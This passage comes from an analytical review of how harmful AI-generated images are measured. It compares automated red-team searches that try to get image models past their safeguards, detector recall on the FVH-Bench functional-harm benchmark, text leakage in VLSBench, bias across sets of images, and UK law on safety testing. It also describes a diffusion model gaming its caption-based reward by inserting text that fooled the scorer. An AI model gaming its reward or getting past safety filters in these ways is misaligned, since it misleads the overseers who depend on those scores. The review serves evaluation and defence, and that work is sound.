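The researchers also checked whether Gemini's verdicts were peculiar to Gemini. Six other vision-language models gave the same verdict on 75% to 84% of 582 labelled images. That sounds reassuring, but the figures also reveal shared errors. When the answer is yes or no, two judges disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. From the reported precision and recall, Gemini made about 112 errors and GPT-5.4 about 107, and they disagreed on about 116 images. If both were wrong on $w$ images, then

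$$112+107-2w=116,\qquad w\approx 52.$$

If the two models' errors were independent, they would have overlapped on only about 21 images. GPT-5.4 shared nearly half of Gemini's errors, although some of these may be mistakes in the human labels. The comparison also leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a precision of 98% but a recall of only 30%. The researchers call it too strict, but excluding a judge that disagrees makes the remaining agreement look better.

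### One search, three success rates

Ma and colleagues scored their own system, AdvPIE, and three older searches with three different judges. An attack succeeded if the prompt passed a text check and the judge flagged at least one of three images. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

| Search | Gemma3-4B | LlavaGuard | Google SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groot | 22.24% | 17.71% | 0.47% |
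| ART | 45.08% | 34.42% | 1.58% |
| FLIRT | 50.06% | 43.36% | 1.31% |
| AdvPIE | 57.83% | 45.41% | 1.70% |

FLIRT's success rate is 50.06%, 43.36% or 1.31%, depending on the judge. Ma and colleagues attribute the lowest rate, from SafeSearch, to the tool being conservative and mainly covering adult content and violence, while their test has eleven categories of harm. Narrow coverage can't be the whole reason, because AdvPIE's corresponding rates were 37.67%, 36.67% and 3.50% in a test of sexual content alone, on a different image model.

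Gemma3-4B both guides AdvPIE's search and scores the results. If AdvPIE had mainly found images that Gemma misjudges, its lead over ART, which Gemma doesn't guide, should shrink under another judge. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the lead shrinks slightly, from 12.8 percentage points with Gemma to 11.0 with LlavaGuard. On FLUX.1-schnell, it grows from 14.9 points to 18.3. Using Gemma for both roles probably doesn't explain AdvPIE's lead, unless LlavaGuard makes the same mistakes.

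AdvPIE also ranked first in human ratings, but with a much lower success rate. Three people rated 220 prompt-image pairs for each search on each image model. On FLUX, at least two of the three saw a success in 11.0% of AdvPIE's pairs, 5.5% of ART's and 5.0% of FLIRT's. Gemma's rate for AdvPIE was 58.7%. That rate gave each prompt three chances to succeed, while people rated single images. If the pairs were a representative sample, three chances could at most triple the human rate, to 33%. The human rate also depends on how many raters must agree, since at least one of the three saw a success in 37.0% of AdvPIE's pairs.

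### What this implies for caption scores

A search that scores pictures by their captions can be misled by errors in either the captioner or the text judge. A harmless picture can score highly because the caption mentions a flame that isn't there, or because the judge rates an accurate caption as more harmful than it is. The search would also tend to abandon harmful pictures whose captions leave out the harm. In HADES, the caption and its score go back to the prompt writer, so these errors could affect every later round.

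This is an inference from searches that used other judges. No published study appears to have tested whether a search steered by caption scores collects images that people consider harmless.

The nearest precedent is *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which wasn't about harm. LLaVA described each generated image, and the reward rose with the description's similarity to the prompt. After training, the pictures matched their prompts better, but nearly all also became more like cartoons or artwork. The paper suggests that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that prompted scenes such as animals riding bicycles mostly appear in cartoons anyway. On a counting task, the trained model put text in its pictures that LLaVA read as the right number. A search for harmful images could similarly settle on harmless pictures that contain alarming words.

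Captions might prevent some other mistakes. NudeNet scored armour and abstract textures as if they were bodies, whereas a captioner would probably just mention the armour. So it's unclear whether a search would exploit a caption score more or less than a detector's score.

A fairly simple test would be to have people rate images with equal caption scores from the first and last rounds of a search, without knowing which round each image came from. If they judged the late images harmful less often than the early ones, the search would have been collecting images whose harm the caption score overstates.

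## Which harms do image scores fail to register?

Suppose a customer asks the bakery's image service for an allergen card that calls an almond cake "nut-free", and the service draws one. Someone with a nut allergy could trust the card, eat the cake and end up in hospital. A judge that checks only for lit candles, nudity and blood would still pass the picture, because it contains none of them.

Most of the judges described so far score what an image depicts. *FVH-Bench* tests functional harm, which comes from what an image enables. A gory picture mainly harms the person who sees it, whereas a forged record harms someone who believes it, and a friendly poster with misleading medical advice harms someone who follows it. Some images cause both kinds of harm, such as a recruitment poster for a violent group that includes a violent picture.

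The benchmark sorts requests by the function of the image:

| Function | How the image supports harm | General example |
|---|---|---|
| Action enablement | It makes a harmful act easier to understand or plan | A diagram of a dangerous procedure |
| Evidence fabrication | It looks like a genuine record or credential | A false certificate |
| Interface simulation | It shows a digital interaction that never happened | An invented chat |
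| Authority mimicry | It lends a false claim the standing of an institution or expert | A fake official notice |
| Persuasive packaging | It makes a harmful claim or offer attractive | A cheerful poster with bad medical advice |

Each request also belongs to one of ten domains: physical hazards and violence, chemical and biological risks, self-harm and substance misuse, medical misguidance, financial fraud, forged identities and credentials, cyber and platform abuse, disinformation, hate and extremism, and sexual content and exploitation.

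### What eleven generators produced

Language-model agents drafted 750 requests for the benchmark. Five people reviewed those that passed an automatic review, and the researchers kept the 669 that at least four reviewers accepted. They sent these to eleven image generators. Three multimodal models then scored each returned image from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the request, how fully it contained the harmful content, and how usable it would be for the harmful purpose.

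The refusal rate of 2.45% mentioned earlier is an average. These are the results for five of the eleven:

| Generator | Refused | Match with request | Harmful content | Usability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
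| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

GPT Image 2 refused more often than any other generator, but the images it returned had the highest harm scores. Wan 2.7 Image refused least often and had the lowest harm scores. Across all eleven generators, the ranking by match was almost the same as the rankings by harmful content (correlation 0.96) and usability (0.95).

The correlation is partly built into the test, because every request asks for something harmful and an image that matches its request well will nearly always be harmful. It suggests that users of the weaker generators saw less harm because the images were poorly drawn, as happened with Stable Diffusion 3.5's smeared images. It isn't evidence that better generators comply more readily.

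Usability varied by function, from 3.57 for fabricated evidence to 4.09 for persuasive packaging. This may be because a single wrong date can spoil a certificate, while a poster with a few mistakes can still be usable.

The researchers checked the automatic scores against human ratings of 300 images, 60 for each function. Three people rated each image without seeing the automatic scores. The human and automatic scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.94 and differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average. The agreement is close, but the researchers deliberately chose images from across the range of scores. Correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than in the full benchmark, where most images score near the top.

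The raters and the automatic judges also saw the request and a description of the harmful function, so they knew what each image was for. The check therefore supports the scores when the judge has this information, but a filter that receives only the finished image lacks it.

Nobody tested whether the images misled anyone. The requests also don't reflect how often people ask for such images, so the benchmark can't measure how much functional harm occurs in practice.

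### How many of these images detectors catch

The researchers then ran several detectors on 500 generated images that people had confirmed as harmful and on 200 harmless controls. The first five rows of the table show dedicated safety models, and the other four show general vision-language models that received either a written safety policy or a set of conditions to check one by one. All the detectors judged the image alone.

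| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard v1.2 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, general policy | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, separate conditions | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate conditions | 90.8% | 0.0% |

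LlavaGuard was a useful check on NudeNet's false alarms about nudity, but it caught only 8 of the 500 images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at almost the same rate. It had received the same written policy as Shieldstral, so a suitable policy isn't enough if the model can't apply it.

The last two rows use a method that, like CLUE, splits rules into conditions. For fabricated evidence, the image must represent a record or a similar factual claim, something visible must suggest that the claim is false or misleading, and the record must be complete enough to use. Cases such as a clearly marked specimen are exempt. The detector flags an image if all three conditions hold for any one function and no exception applies.

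This raised recall by about 30 percentage points with each model, but the conditions may not explain the whole gain. When the model first judges an image safe under the conditions, it reviews the image up to twice more, and a further call verifies any new finding of harm, whereas the general policy gets only one call. A fairer comparison would give the general policy the same extra reviews. The conditions also follow the benchmark's own five functions, so they may work less well on harms defined by others.

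The extra reviews also increase the number of model calls. The paper reports an average of 1.57 calls per image, but an image that the detector finally passes needs at least three. The average on everyday traffic, where most images are harmless, would therefore be about three or more.

### Why zero false alarms is weaker than it looks

Even with no false alarms in 200 controls, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 were functionally harmful, only about 6% of the best detector's flags would be correct.

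The controls were probably also easy to recognize as harmless. They showed everyday, educational and administrative scenes in the same formats as the harmful images, such as guides, notices and documents. Harder controls would include accurate advice about a dangerous medicine or a genuine warning that reproduces a scam message. CLUE's test used images that came close to breaking a rule, which is a better way to find false alarms.

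All 200 controls came from GPT Image 2, the generator with the best match scores. A weaker generator might draw a harmless invoice with figures that don't add up, and a detector that looks for contradictions might mistake it for a forgery. Controls from all eleven generators would show how often this happens.

Some functional harm can't be detected from the image alone. A judge can notice the contradiction if the allergen card includes a picture of a cake covered in almonds, but needs the recipe if the card has only lettering. A false record without visible contradictions can look exactly like a true one, so any judge that receives only the image must give both the same verdict.

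Captions could also lose the effect of an image's layout. In another part of the study, five people compared 100 generated images with plain-text versions of the same requests and rated how well each supported the harmful function. The images scored higher for all five functions, with the largest gaps for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces. The plain-text versions were not captions, but the comparison shows that layout matters. A caption might repeat every word on a false certificate without mentioning how official it looks.

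### Harm that depends on the accompanying words

A photograph of an almond cake labelled "nut-free" is dangerous to someone with a nut allergy, although the photograph is harmless on its own and the same label would be harmless on a plain sponge. A score for the photograph alone can't register this danger, because it would be the same if the label read "contains almonds".

A realistic image of a crowd can be an honest illustration in one post and false evidence of a riot in another. Red teams usually store the image and its prompt, but not the text a user will later publish with it. Raters in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* had trouble judging what an edited image was meant to do because they lacked this context.

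Benchmarks for models that read images together with text have had a related problem. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that the text often revealed the danger in the image, so a model could refuse correctly without using the image. Write $J(t,x)$ for a safety judge's verdict on text $t$ with image $x$, and $J(t)$ for its verdict on the text alone. They say that an unsafe pair leaks visual information if

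$$J(t,x)=J(t)=\text{unsafe}.$$

They ran Llama Guard 3 Vision on four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs judged unsafe | Pairs also judged unsafe from the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% |
| JailbreakV (raw requests) | 65.36% | 65.00% |
| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91% | 30.00% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% |

Removing the image hardly changed the results, which could mean either that the datasets don't need the images or that images have little effect on the judge's scores. A second experiment supports the first explanation. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety using only text, and it gave safe responses to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe. The best method that trained on images and text together reached 96.6% and 99.9%. If the datasets had needed the images, training on text alone should have done much worse.

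They then built a set of 2,241 pairs in which the text is neutral and the danger becomes clear only with the image. On these pairs, training on text alone was less effective than training on images and text. The models in these experiments answer questions about images and don't generate them, so the figures don't measure how often text-to-image models produce this kind of harm.

The leak may also affect a newer result. When Llama Guard 4 received the prompt as well as the image in *FVH-Bench*, its recall rose from 14.6% to 43.0%. The prompt may have helped it interpret the image, or it may have recognised the prompt itself as harmful, since human reviewers had accepted only prompts with a clear harmful objective. The comparison lacks a run with the prompt alone, which would help to separate these explanations.

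When harm depends on both image and text, a tester could show the judge the same image with a harmless text and a harmful one, and the same text with a different image. A judge that assesses every combination correctly must be using both the image and the text. The Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 benchmark that *FVH-Bench* cites, uses such harmless look-alikes to test whether models can recognise hate speech from words and pictures together.

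### Patterns that no single image shows

Suppose the bakery asks for 100 pictures of "a baker at work" and 95 of them show men. Each picture is harmless, so a perfect judge of single images would give the set a harm rate of zero, the same rate it would give a set with 50 men and 50 women.

Moderation tools struggle to recognise stereotypes, such as degrading caricatures, in a single image. Even a tool that recognised every caricature would miss a skewed portrayal of a group, because the skew exists only in the proportions across many images.

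To measure it, a tester has to label a different property. Let $a_i=1$ if image $i$ shows a woman and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images, the gap from a reference share $q$ is

$$\hat{D}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i-q.$$

With 5 women in 100 pictures and a reference of 50%, the gap is −45 percentage points. The tester also has to justify the reference, which could be 50%, the share of women among the country's bakers, or their share among the town's bakers. These can give different gaps, and the tester can't determine which reference is right by generating more images.

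Small sets of images are unreliable for measuring gender balance. If a model draws men and women equally often, four pictures will all show the same gender one time in eight. With 100 pictures, the share of women would usually fall between 40% and 60%. The tester should also count every image generated from a fixed set of prompts, because the images a search selects are poor evidence of the proportions ordinary users see.

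A set of pictures can show equal numbers of men and women and still stereotype them. If the women are always serving customers while the men bake, a tester would have to label roles as well as gender to detect the pattern. Automatic labels add errors, because a program has to infer gender or ethnicity from appearance and may do this better for some groups than for others.

Safety filters can themselves skew who appears in the images users receive. Suppose a model makes 50 harmless pictures of women and 50 of men, and a nudity filter wrongly withholds 20% of the pictures of women but only 2% of those of men. Users receive 40 pictures of women and 49 of men, so the share of women falls from 50% to 45%. The harm score may even improve, because fewer flagged images reach users.

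HEIM (2023) and T2ISafety (2025), both cited in *FVH-Bench*, measure bias or fairness as well as the harm in single images. Harm can also depend on the order of the images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), by Leng and colleagues, studies hateful meaning that develops over several pictures in a story. A judge needs the whole sequence to score this kind of harm.

### Images that testers may not generate

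Testers can't lawfully produce some of the images that a judge would score. UK law already forbids creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers could face criminal liability for making such images even during safety testing.

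The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes the same obstacle for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. It argues that if the law prevents developers from testing, they cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix works.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this by letting a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The defence can cover investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether the technology can be used to create it. The minister may attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

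The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. Parliament has to approve regulations first, and none appear to have followed by early December, so a developer shouldn't assume that the defence already applies.

The UK government intends to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that these organisations could test models before release, but that some campaigners think the measures don't go far enough.

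The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It had not taken effect in late August 2026. The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise ordinary AI developers. The new defence could cover investigators who need to possess such a model for testing.

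In England and Wales, the testing defence can cover only offences concerning sexual and obscene material. It doesn't cover forgery, so it wouldn't automatically protect a tester who broke another law by generating a realistic false document.

### What a tester can measure without the image

A tester can run requests through the prompt check with no image model attached. Let $b$ be the share of requests that the check blocks, and let $h$ be the unknown share of the remaining requests that would produce a forbidden image. For one image per request, the rate of forbidden images is

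$$(1-b)\,h\le 1-b.$$

If the check blocks 990 of 1,000 requests, at most 1% of those requests could produce a forbidden image. The true rate may be far lower, because the model may be unable to draw the image or may refuse to. In the bakery's original test, the prompt check blocked 20 of 100 requests, so the limit would have been 80%, although only 28% of requests led to a picture of a lit candle. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers may write different ones.

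Even testing prompts requires legal advice, because the offences listed in the Act include requesting a fake intimate image of an adult as well as creating one.

An organisation that lawfully holds forbidden images could test the output filter separately and publish only its recall, $r$. The share of requests that lead to a visible forbidden image is then at most

$$(1-b)(1-r),$$

provided that the filter works equally well on the images that the model would produce. With $b=99\%$ and $r=95\%$, the limit is 0.05%. The condition may well fail. Kharlapenko and colleagues' results suggest that the nudity that gets past strict safeguards is often the kind that detectors miss, so recall measured on a general collection could be too high.

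Testers can substitute lawful material, for example by measuring how well the safeguards block sexual images of adults, much as Moderator replaced harmful targets with harmless ones. This shows whether the filters work in general. But a provider may have stricter safeguards for images of children, or its classifier may recognise those images less reliably, so the success rate for the substitute could be higher or lower than the rate for images of children.

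A developer can also compare its training data with lists of known abuse images and remove any matches. The discovery of such images in LAION-5B showed that this is worth doing, but a model trained on clean data may still produce forbidden images by combining things it learned from lawful pictures.

Reports from outside the laboratory show that the harm is real, but they don't measure any model's failure rate because the number of attempts is unknown. According to the UK government, the Internet Watch Foundation's reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. More people may have made such images, or investigators may have found a larger share of them. The reports may also include images from models whose safeguards somebody had removed.

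If authorised testing begins, testers could publish how many requests they made, how many the safeguards blocked, and how many images people judged illegal, without releasing the images. Outsiders couldn't check those judgements, but a second authorised organisation could label the same images independently and publish how often its labels matched the testers'.
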